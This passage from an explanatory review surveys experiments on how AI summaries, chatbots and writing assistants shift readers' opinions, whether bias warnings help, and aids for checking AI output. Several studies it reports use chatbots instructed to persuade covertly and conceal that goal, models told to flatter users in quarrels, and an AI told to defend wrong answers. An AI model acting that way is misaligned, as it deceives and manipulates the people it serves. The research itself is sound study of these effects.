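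Some pages contained false health claims, which the researchers corrected at the end, so this was not purely a test of slant among true statements. It is closer to a test of whether readers notice that a summary covers only one side when the other side is a few lines below it. Readers may have noticed and been swayed anyway, but nobody asked them whether they had noticed.

People may have checked less carefully when the page had a summary. They spent about as long on the page with or without one, so those who read the summary's 100 extra words probably spent less time on the results. But the researchers didn't track what people looked at, and the results had no working links, so nobody could check by opening one.

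In four of six comparisons, the summaries had a stronger effect on people who trusted AI more. This doesn't clearly support the neutrality hypothesis, because the trust question was about whether AI gives accurate information, not whether it is impartial. Participants also answered it after seeing the page, so a summary they found convincing may have raised their trust in AI. People who knew less about a topic were also more easily swayed by summaries of its benefits, which can be explained without any belief about machines.

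The larger problem is that Xu and colleagues compared a summary with no summary, so the experiment can't show that AI authorship mattered. The summary box repeated one side's claims and was quick to read, and one written by a health journalist could have shifted people's views just as much.

### Shopping with a summary

According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. This widely repeated figure comes from the published version of Alessa and colleagues' paper. The researchers had 70 people read either reviews or summaries of them, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. That difference is 32 percentage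 points, or a relative increase of about 60%, not 32%.

The researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the tone, for instance from negative to positive, so the results don't show how chatbots affect shoppers in general. In the table above, most of the models made reviews more negative about as often as more positive, so the average shopper might see no net push towards buying. People who read a summary had no review to compare it with. The experiment shows that they believed the summary, and they would presumably also have believed a misleading one from a shop assistant.

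In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags). Participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, then whichever they had not yet seen. After each step they rated the product on a five-point scale. The researchers had edited Amazon's own summaries by hand to make one positive and one negative version. For the camera, they changed "fast" autofocus to "slow". The study therefore tested error rather than slant, because a negative summary shown with glowing reviews was plainly wrong about them.

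A summary shown before the reviews moved attitudes by about 0.9 points in its own direction, compared with about 0.4 for one shown after them. The reviews moved people about equally in either position. When the two sources conflicted, people went with the reviews. Readers can evidently correct much of a bad summary's effect, at least when the source is already on their screen. On a real page they would have to scroll or click to see it, and in the browser experiment with Google's summaries, people clicked less when a summary was there.

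Participants ranked the reviews as far more helpful than the summaries. "I listen to people over AI," one wrote. Yet in about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had changed their ratings more. The opposite mismatch occurred in only about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognized reliance and argue that making people more sceptical of AI may not help, because these people were already sceptical.

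Some of the mismatch may not be an illusion. A review can help a shopper by confirming what they already think, without changing the rating. A preference for reviews is also not quite a preference for people over machines, since a review describes somebody's experience with a product in detail and a summary mostly gives verdicts. A fair comparison would need a summary written by a human editor.

### Summaries of other people's arguments

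On social media, a summary may also tell readers what other people think. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, tested two kinds of summary with 144 people who read simulated discussions. A summary that showed what percentage of commenters agreed or disagreed made readers conform to the majority more than the comments alone did. A prose summary of the main arguments made polarized discussions seem balanced, and readers changed their opinions less.

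In the second case, the summary misled readers by seeming to take no side. Readers who worry about slant usually look for a summary that favors one side. If 90 of 100 commenters are on one side, a summary with one sentence for each side sounds fair but gives the other ten half of the space. This kind of distortion is a particular problem if people expect machines to be neutral, because the summary looks the way they expect.

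In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) report two experiments on simulated social media. People who saw AI summaries of a discussion wrote better comments, without becoming systematically more toxic. But they engaged less with the discussion, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summary. A platform could reasonably want the better comments, but people see less of what others said and take their topics from the summary.

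### Influence without a measure of checking

These experiments give good evidence that summaries influence readers, but most did not measure whether readers checked the summaries for accuracy.

| Experiment | Could readers see the source? | Comparison | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | No | Wikipedia | Opinions |
| Karell and colleagues | No | Wikipedia or a historians' blog | Recall |
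| Xu and colleagues | Yes, as short extracts | No summary | Attitudes, intentions, policy support |
| UC San Diego | No | The original review | Willingness to buy |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | The same reader's earlier rating | Attitudes, willingness to buy |
| Govers and colleagues | Yes | Comments alone | Opinions, engagement |
| Heseltine and colleagues | Yes | No summary | Comments, engagement |

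Engagement with a discussion is the closest measure of scrutiny, because someone who reads fewer comments is less likely to notice what the summary left out. But people skip comments for many reasons, and may also skip them after reading a human moderator's summary. Only the history experiments included a human-written account, and it differed from the AI versions in wording and emphasis as well as in author.

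Matched human summaries would separate two possible effects. One is that AI writes in a way that persuades, for instance because its sentences are easier to read. To test this, an editor would write summaries with the same slant and length as the AI's, and readers would see no label on either. The other is that readers treat the same words differently if they think a machine wrote them. The imaginary experiment with 200 paper buyers could test this if some of them read a balanced summary instead of a slanted one. The quantity of interest is

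effect of the label on slant = (shift caused by slant under the AI label) − (shift caused by slant under the human label)

where each shift is the difference in opinion between readers of a slanted summary and readers of a balanced one. The neutrality hypothesis predicts a number above zero.

Related evidence suggests that the number is small. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an AI expert wrote it, some that a human expert did, and others nothing. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, the labels changed who people thought had written the message but didn't significantly change how persuasive it was. However, readers know that a policy message is meant to persuade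 them, and they may be less wary of a text presented only as a summary.

Detecting a small difference between the effects of slant under human and AI labels takes many readers. If slant shifted opinions by 0.25 standard deviations under the human label and 0.35 under the AI label, an experiment would need about 12,500 readers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting how many readers open the source tests the hypothesis more directly and needs far fewer readers. If 20% of readers opened it under the human label and 15% under the AI label, about 900 readers with each label would be enough.

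## Telling readers that the AI may be biased

Suppose Ruth's chatbot displayed a notice that its summaries can be one-sided. This bias warning would go further than an AI label because it would give her a reason to doubt that the machine is neutral. If she then believed the owners' account of the mill less firmly, an experimenter would probably count the warning as a success. But she might have become less sure either because she scrolled up to the translation and found that the works council blames the owners for moving orders abroad, or because she trusted the whole summary a little less without checking anything.

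Ruth can check the summary by scrolling up, or discount it by trusting it less. Discounting takes no time, and it is her only option when a sentence is in German. But it lowers her belief in the true parts of the summary as well as the misleading ones, and it can't supply what the summary left out.

Most experiments on warnings measure how far an AI shifts people's opinions. That shift gets smaller whether people check what the AI says or discount it without checking. To tell which happened, researchers have to record what people looked at, or test the warning on an AI that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and few have done either.

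### Warned about a persuasive chatbot

Some of the largest effects come from experiments in which a chatbot tries to change people's minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice. Another saw the EU's label for AI-generated content, on a card before the chat and a banner during it. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

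Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 with the label alone. The label added little information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Support rose by only 6.3 points among people who saw the instructions. They also argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and sent slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

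People can think of objections to a claim without checking whether it is true, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not measure whether anyone looked anything up. The disclosure was also unusually complete. It included the chatbot's position, its method and the order to conceal its goal, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. An organization that wants to persuade people secretly won't volunteer its instructions, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

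A vaguer warning can work too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two studies with a total of 3,208 Americans, who discussed housing policy or another political topic with a chatbot instructed to shift their views. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models make honest mistakes, can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", and may present information "in a biased or selective way". This is one of the most direct challenges to the belief that machines are neutral among the warnings researchers have tried.

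The warning cut the shift in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second study, some participants also learned which position their chatbot would argue, but this did not reduce the shift significantly further. Trust in generative AI in general fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance.

The finding that warned people shifted less is solid, but "about half" is less certain than the interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift by 2.06 points, from an average of 8.42 without a warning, which is nearer a quarter. The two calculations give different weight to different topics. The chatbot also argued against anyone who started with a clear opinion, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. Some of the 8.42 points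 may therefore not be persuasion, in which case the warning removed a larger share of the real effect.

Both experiments also put people into conversations that they might never have had. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a 2026 field experiment whose title gives its main result, argues that surveys probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument, and few users raise any given political topic. But it adds that surveys could understate the danger, since people may trust a familiar chatbot that draws on their earlier conversations. If chatbots persuade people only weakly in everyday use, there is less persuasion for warnings to prevent.

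### When the chatbot is right

Every chatbot in those two experiments was trying to persuade, so resisting it counted as success. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested warnings about a chatbot that was correcting people's mistakes. They recruited 2,144 Americans who agreed with at least one of six popular beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for citizens. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1 and instructed to stay truthful, spent three rounds trying to persuade each person of the economists' view.

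Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- a blank waiting screen
- an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts
- a "light" warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the reader opposed, which might lead to "subtle biases"
- a "heavy" warning that added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party

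On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the heavy one. The light warning weakened the correction by 23% and the heavy one by 28%. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% gave it up completely without a warning and 22.1% did after the heavy one. If the economists' consensus is right, the warnings left people with less accurate beliefs than they would have had without one.

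DiGiuseppe and Robison told Republicans that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right. Both warnings used only genuine facts and photographs, including material from Altman's record. The model's overall lean can hardly be both left and right, yet both parties resisted the corrections more after the warnings, with no significant difference between the parties. Their resistance therefore can't have come from learning something reliable about ChatGPT.

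In the transcripts, people who saw the heavy warning wrote and argued more, and there was little sign that they simply dismissed the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had responded similarly. Arguing back protected people from a hidden campaign in one experiment, but helped them keep a misconception in the other.

Suppose a warning reduces the influence of misleading conversations by 48% and that of accurate ones by 28%, and that an accurate conversation does as much good as a misleading one does harm. The warning then does more good than harm only if more than 37% of the conversations are misleading (28 ÷ 76). This is only a rough guide, because the two percentages come from different warnings, models and topics, but 37% would be a very high share for an ordinary chatbot.

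*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found the same trade-off in people's existing attitudes. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better at finding correct answers when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

### When people can see for themselves

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings about an AI that was usually right. Participants played clinicians and classified pictures of tissue samples as healthy or diseased by judging whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI recommendation appeared above each picture. The AI was wrong on 10 of 60 samples, always those with the same mixture of cells, so its bias was consistent. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

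In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", others read that 80% were correct, and others read neither statement. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The table gives the share of mistakes on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

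| Experiment and group | While the AI gave advice | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

On the samples that the AI got right, warned participants made about as few mistakes as unwarned ones. So in the first two experiments, the warning helped people tell good advice from bad instead of just making them doubt everything. This result is rare in this literature.

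The evidence is weaker than the table makes it look, though. Vicente and Matute recommend telling people an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be chance. Even the difference between the "20% wrong" group and people told nothing was reliable only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. In the third experiment, the general warning made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice. Afterwards, warned participants made fewer mistakes than unwarned ones, but that difference was not reliable either. Vicente and Matute infer a benefit because the unwarned group did reliably worse than people who had never had AI advice, while the warned group did not. This is weaker evidence than a reliable difference between the warned and unwarned groups would be.

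A warning may work mainly by reminding people to look for the AI's mistakes. The warnings don't seem to have worked by correcting people's beliefs about how often the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, its real error rate was about 17%. Students who had read nothing about it guessed 22%, the closest of the three groups, but followed its bad advice most often. Those who had read that it was 80% correct guessed that 35% of its advice was wrong. As with the student pilots and their monitor, people who knew that the machine made mistakes didn't always look for them.

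Participants could easily check the AI in this task. In earlier studies with the same task, people working alone made mistakes on at most 6% of samples, so a participant who doubted the AI only had to glance at the picture. Ruth could check for the missing works council almost as easily, but the mistranslated *eventuell* would be harder for her to check.

Older work on search engines gives the best evidence that a bias warning can change where people look. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Participants read short biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the rivals in Britain's 2015 election, then had up to 15 minutes to research them on a mock search engine. Everyone could see the same 30 results, but for some, pages favouring one candidate came first.

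Without an alert, votes for the candidate favoured by the ranking rose by 39.0%. A banner naming that candidate reduced the increase to 22.1%, and adding a mark beside each result to show which candidate it supported reduced it to 13.8%. With alerts, people also clicked more on lower-ranked results and spent more time on them, so at least some were checking. Participants with a balanced ranking saw a banner saying that the page did not seem to favour either candidate, so their alert was accurate too.

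An alert like this depends on someone already knowing the slant. Epstein and colleagues had four people rate every page beforehand, and nobody could do that for each summary a chatbot writes. Participants were also told to do some research, unlike Ruth, who had ten minutes. Only alternating the results between pages favouring each candidate removed the effect completely.

### When people write with the AI

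Warnings about bias have failed when AI helps people write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote short essays with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. In the first experiment, the suggestions favoured standardized tests in schools. In the second, they took the liberal side on the death penalty and genetically modified food, and the conservative side on fracking and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes.

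In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant held attitudes closer to its position, and most had not noticed its bias or its influence on them. In the first experiment, another group read a list of AI-written arguments in favour of testing, and their attitudes shifted less, so the influence came partly from writing with the suggestions and not just from reading the arguments. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, the senior author, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that "nothing helped".

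A warning about bias can lead people to discount what an AI assistant tells them, but when they write an essay with the assistant, they are partly the source of the text themselves. Psychologists have long known that people who write in favour of a position tend to move towards it, and a warning about the assistant gives them no reason to doubt sentences that they remember choosing. They also have no obvious original to compare the essay with, because no version was written without the assistant.

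The content of the warning may also matter. Naaman describes it as a warning that the AI was biased, but Scientific American describes it as a warning about misinformation. Participants who took it as a warning about misinformation would have been looking for errors, although the text was slanted.

A warning did little better with chatbots that flatter. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner above the chat that read, in part, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The banner made people see the chatbot as slightly less objective (by 0.11 standard deviations), but it did not reliably reduce their belief that they had been in the right or make them more willing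 to repair the relationship.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of an AI without changing its influence, and that they may give a false sense of protection. But the two effects are almost the same size. The warning changed people's perception of the AI by 0.11 standard deviations and lowered their belief that they had been in the right by 0.08, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.19 to an increase of 0.03. This is weak evidence that the warning affected perception more than influence. It seems safer to conclude that it did very little to either.

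A study of reading, the situation closest to Ruth's, found a clearer gap between trust and reliance. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, gave people a misleading, one-sided ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI reflects the biases in its training data and can make things up. This lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but they relied on the article's claims about as much as people who had not read the passage. The article was about as influential when the byline named a human author.

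ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", made no difference when it appeared after the article. In a second experiment, a correction addressing the article's claims reduced the article's influence, which disappeared completely only when people read both the passage and the correction. Each group in the first experiment had only about 100 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the passage. Still, readers seem able to believe that AI is unreliable and then judge an AI's article by how convincing it is.

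### Why the results differ

The table summarizes the main experiments. In all of them except DiGiuseppe and Robison's, the warning was meant to reduce a misleading or one-sided influence.

| Experiment | Warning and when people saw it | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Banner naming the favoured candidate, or banner plus a mark beside each result; during the search | Researching two candidates | Rise in votes for the favoured candidate fell from 39.0% to 22.1%, or to 13.8% with marks |
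| Spearing and colleagues | Passage on why AI can mislead, before reading; ChatGPT's disclaimer, after reading | Reading a one-sided article | No reliable change in reliance on the article |
| Vicente and Matute | The AI's error rate, or a general notice of bias and error; before the task | Classifying tissue samples | Mistakes where the AI was wrong fell from 29% to 13%, 30% to 17%, and 35% to 32% |
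| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Notice that the assistant was biased; before or after writing | Writing an essay with autocomplete | No reduction in the shift |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"; throughout the chat | Discussing one's own quarrel | Belief in being right 0.08 standard deviations lower, not reliable |
| Orchinik and Rand | Notice that AI can be selective and can have instructions to persuade; before the chat | Discussing politics | Shift about 48% smaller |
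| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's own instructions; before the chat | Discussing a policy | Shift fell from 12.6 to 6.3 points |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Notice that ChatGPT leans against the reader's party; before the chat | Discussing an economic misconception | Accurate correction 23% to 28% weaker |

Specific warnings worked better than general ones in some experiments but not in others. Epstein and colleagues' marks beside each result showed people where to look for the other side. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than their even-handed notice, probably because they linked ChatGPT to a party the reader disliked. Orchinik and Rand's extra sentence only gave the position the chatbot would take, which most people would have worked out after its first message. More detail seems to help when it gives readers something to do or links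 the AI to a group they want to resist.

The AI's role probably matters too. Warnings worked when a chatbot argued for a position and people could argue back. They failed, or nearly failed, when the AI supplied sentences for the user's own writing or took the user's side in a quarrel. But disagreement between the AI and the user can't be the whole explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that their disclosure worked better on people who initially opposed the policy. Spearing and colleagues' article also argued for a position, and the warning passage didn't help, though readers couldn't argue back. A summary is more like that article than like a debate, so the success of warnings in conversation is a poor guide to what they would do for Ruth.

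Readers may also stop noticing a warning, or misread it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that a disclaimer at the top of an AI's answer had no more influence on participants than having no disclaimer (average ratings of 3.11 and 3.12). Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest or knew its limits, and one said it made them more confident in the information. A permanent line at the bottom of a chatbot's window could easily have both problems.

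People may be swayed by a slant even if they notice it without being warned. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested this with 299 Democrats and Republicans, who talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without knowing which they had. In one task, they divided a city's budget between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7% and gave veterans 5.5% more. The models used much the same persuasive techniques but, like Ruth's summary, were slanted in what they emphasized, such as safety or fairness.

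Of the people who used a slanted chatbot, 54% recognized that it was biased, but they were no less influenced than the others. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. People who said they knew more than most about AI were less influenced in one comparison, but few of the other comparisons gave clear results, and people who rate their own knowledge highly may differ in other ways. Fisher and colleagues treat the link between AI knowledge and lower influence as a hypothesis for further work, and it only weakly supports the hope that education about AI will solve the problem.

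Epstein and colleagues found that, with an alert, people who noticed the bias were less affected by the ranking than those who did not, but without an alert they were more affected. The belief that search engines are neutral may explain this. Someone who holds that belief and notices that most of the top results favour Cameron may conclude that the evidence favours Cameron. In a 2012 survey that Epstein and colleagues cite, 66% of people who used search engines called them a fair and unbiased source of information. An alert prevents this mistake by telling people that the ranking itself is biased. The experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is right, warnings help mainly by telling people what a slant means, because noticing it is not enough.

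### Does the belief in neutrality matter?

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment is the best evidence that warning people about an AI's bias makes it less persuasive. Their warnings made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Participants then accepted less of what it told them, even though its instructions stayed the same. So the appearance of neutrality seems to be part of what makes a chatbot persuasive, as the hypothesis requires.

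The experiment doesn't completely isolate the belief that machines are neutral. The heavy warning also slightly reduced people's trust in AI to provide reliable information, so some of the resistance may have come from doubts about accuracy. The study looked at whether people accept what the AI tells them. Participants had nothing to open or compare, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have made them check more.

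In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), participants read AI search answers slanted for or against ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic were more influenced by the slant, while people with more prior trust in AI were less influenced. These are only correlations, as in most research on the heuristic.

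Nobody in that experiment saw a warning. If warnings work by removing the belief that machines are neutral, they should help most the people who hold it most strongly and do little for those who already suspect a bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people's earlier trust in AI made no difference to how well the warnings worked, but trust is the wrong measure for testing this prediction. A researcher would have to ask people, before the warning, how impartial they think machines are.

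### Assistants that take a side openly

A company could also build an assistant that openly takes a side, as a newspaper columnist does. Ruth could ask one assistant to summarize the article for the owners and another to summarize it for the works council. She would know which way each summary leaned, and she would find in the second what the first had left out. This wouldn't depend on her remembering to be suspicious. Epstein and colleagues eliminated the ranking effect in a similar way, by alternating search results.

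Companies have little reason to tell readers that their AI may be biased. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports on a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in chatbots' answers on contentious topics. When researchers prompted the models to be more neutral, more users trusted them. A company that wants users' trust will therefore try to make its chatbot sound neutral, which does not necessarily remove its bias.

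People might also dismiss an assistant because it is openly partisan. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants resisted accurate corrections from a chatbot that they merely suspected of being on the other side, and an openly partisan one might meet more resistance. Many people would presumably pick an assistant that agreed with them, and Cheng and colleagues found that people trust a flattering one more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that people who learned a chatbot's purpose wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

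A partisan assistant could lose readers' trust and still help them judge claims more accurately, if disagreeing with it made them check the claims more carefully. To test this, researchers would have to ask people to judge a mixture of true and false claims, with help from an assistant that is neutral, on their side or against them, and count how many they get right. Measuring how much the assistant changes people's opinions wouldn't show whether they judge more accurately.

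## Tools that help readers check

A bias warning is the same whatever the chatbot has just written, so it doesn't help Ruth decide which sentence to doubt. Other aids give her information about the particular text, or make her do some work before she accepts it. Most of them change one of three terms in the checking inequality. A confidence label is meant to give the reader a better estimate of *p*, the chance that a claim is wrong. A link to the right paragraph lowers *c*, the time and effort a check takes. A translation back into the reader's own language raises *d*, the chance that a check finds the fault. Researchers have tested all three kinds of aid, mostly on errors and hardly ever on slant.

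### Judging a translation without knowing the language

People who can't read a translation have the most to gain from a better way to check it. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine a neighbour who needed COVID-19 guidance in Spanish. Each participant judged whether 20 machine translations were safe to share or needed a bilingual person's review, first unaided and then again with one of four aids. Bilingual annotators had already classed ten of the translations as safe and ten as needing review. The researchers analysed answers from 72 of the 73 participants.

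The aids were:

- error highlights, which marked suspect words in the Spanish as minor, major or critical errors
- a written explanation, in which a language model assessed the translation in a few sentences
- a back-translation, in which Google Translate turned the Spanish into English again
- a question-and-answer table

The table takes four steps to make:

1. A language model splits the English sentence into single facts and writes questions about them. For "Some patients have very mild symptoms, similar to a cold", one question would be "What kind of symptoms do some patients have?"
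2. A translation program turns the Spanish back into English.
3. The model answers each question twice, once from the original English and once from the back-translation.
4. The table shows the two answers side by side, in orange if they are nearly the same and in blue if they differ.

Suppose the translator had written *graves* (severe) instead of *leves* (mild). The table would show "very mild symptoms" next to "very severe symptoms", in blue, and a reader who knows no Spanish could see the problem.

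The last two columns below come from adding up the paper's counts of individual decisions. Each cell shows the figure without the aid, then with it.

| Aid | Correct decisions | Bad translations accepted | Good translations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59% → 65% | 53% → 46% | 27% → 25% |
| Written explanation | 63% → 69% | 47% → 32% | 27% → 31% |
| Back-translation | 60% → 72% | 49% → 38% | 31% → 19% |
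| Question-and-answer table | 66% → 77% | 46% → 31% | 22% → 15% |

Every aid except the error highlights reliably improved decisions. The highlights marked words in a language the participants couldn't read, and some complained that they still didn't know what the marked words meant. Written explanations made people less likely to accept bad translations, about as much as the tables did, but people also rejected slightly more good ones. Back-translations and tables made both kinds of mistake less common.

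The group with the tables made the best decisions, but it was already ahead before it saw them. Back-translation improved decisions by about as much, and the two groups' final scores did not differ reliably. Only 18 people used each aid, and the paper compares the aids as if each group's 360 or so decisions came from 360 different people. The ranking is therefore less certain than the finding that some aids help. People with a table still accepted nearly a third of the bad translations.

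Ki and colleagues did not report how long each aid took to use. The whole session took a median of 15 minutes, and participants rated the tables as no more tiring than the other aids.

Back-translation can also hide a mistake. Suppose an English firm writes "the mill will eventually close" and the translator uses *eventuell*, which means "possibly". If the program makes the same mistake in reverse, the English reader sees "eventually" again and assumes the translation is correct. The tables share this weakness because they use the back-translation. Ki and colleagues cite earlier experiments with mixed results, including one from 2021 in which back-translation made people more confident in translations without improving their decisions.

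Ruth's problem is also the reverse of the one in the experiment, because she knows the language of the translation but not of the original. A back-translation into German would not help her. A model that reads German could answer the questions from both the German article and the English version, but she would then be trusting a second machine's German. This check would help only when the two machines made different mistakes.

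A table of questions could in principle reveal slant if a program built it from the full article and tried to answer the questions from the summary. The program would find no answer to "What does the works council say about profits?", but it would find none to most of its other questions either, because a summary leaves out most of an article. A person or program would have to decide which omissions matter, and that decision could itself be slanted.

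### Cheaper checks: passages and links

People who can read the source need a quicker way to check answers against it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much time such tools save and how many errors people miss when using them. They had 162 Americans judge 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it mainly found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third read a different AI's explanation of whether the answer was right.

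| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| AI answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers each group saw were wrong. The groups did not differ reliably in overall accuracy, but they made different kinds of mistakes. People who read explanations accepted nearly every right answer and more than half of the wrong ones. People who saw three paragraphs took 13 seconds less per judgement than those who had the article and caught at least as many errors, but they rejected more right answers.

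Signal-detection sensitivity works out at roughly 2.0 with the whole article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the explanations. The aids therefore changed how suspicious people were much more than how well they told right answers from wrong ones. The explanations may also have been unusually misleading. Irons and colleagues told participants that a second AI would check each answer, but they instructed that AI to justify the answer even when it was wrong, though its explanations sometimes disputed the answer anyway. An AI instructed to argue both sides might do less harm.

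The three paragraphs would not have helped Ruth find the slant in her summary, because the program picked the paragraphs that shared the most words with the AI's answer. If the summary is about energy prices, such a program will retrieve the owners' remarks about energy prices, which will confirm it. Ruth needs the paragraphs that have the least in common with the summary. The whole article contains them, which may be why it has an advantage for complicated answers. People with the whole article judged lists and summaries more accurately than people with an explanation did, and slightly more accurately than people with the three paragraphs, though the second difference could be due to chance.

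A link to a source makes checking easier too, but it can reassure readers who never follow it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. Participants trusted answers with references more, and broken or invented references raised their trust just as much as real ones.

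Li and Aral kept the answers the same and varied only what surrounded them, so the experiment shows that references persuade people whether or not they support the text. That is not quite evidence of over-reliance, because an invented reference doesn't make an answer wrong. The trust score also combined ratings of accuracy, completeness and bias, among others, so it can't show whether references made the AI seem fairer or just better informed.

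People who saw an AI answer with references clicked more and spent longer on the page than people who saw the same answer without them. Some of them were presumably checking the answer, but references also give people more to click on. Among people who saw AI answers, those who trusted the answers more clicked more and spent less time, so people don't always click because they doubt the answer.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that when a language model's answers came with clickable sources, people relied more on its correct answers and less on its incorrect ones. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. According to Warren and colleagues, Kim and colleagues also found that people who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers.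 Sources therefore seem to help people who check them but may mislead those who don't, who were a large majority of the students in Ouyang and Narechania's study.

Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when they noticed an inconsistency in the explanation. Such a clue raises a reader's estimate of *p* and requires no extra effort. The planned vote in Ruth's article was one of these clues, but a summary is likely to remove them because it has fewer sentences that could contradict one another.

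### Marks of confidence and doubt

A system could also mark the doubtful parts of its answer to show readers where to check. Li and Aral coloured phrases according to how confident the model was. The colours lowered trust, and lowered it more when they marked only the uncertain phrases than when they marked the confident ones too. People who saw the colours also clicked less and spent less time on the answers, so they seem to have discounted the text instead of checking it.

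Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied what people want from such marks and what they do without them. They surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they checked chatbots' answers some of the time but not always, 39 said they never checked, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online for more information, reading the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what others had written about the topic. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom.

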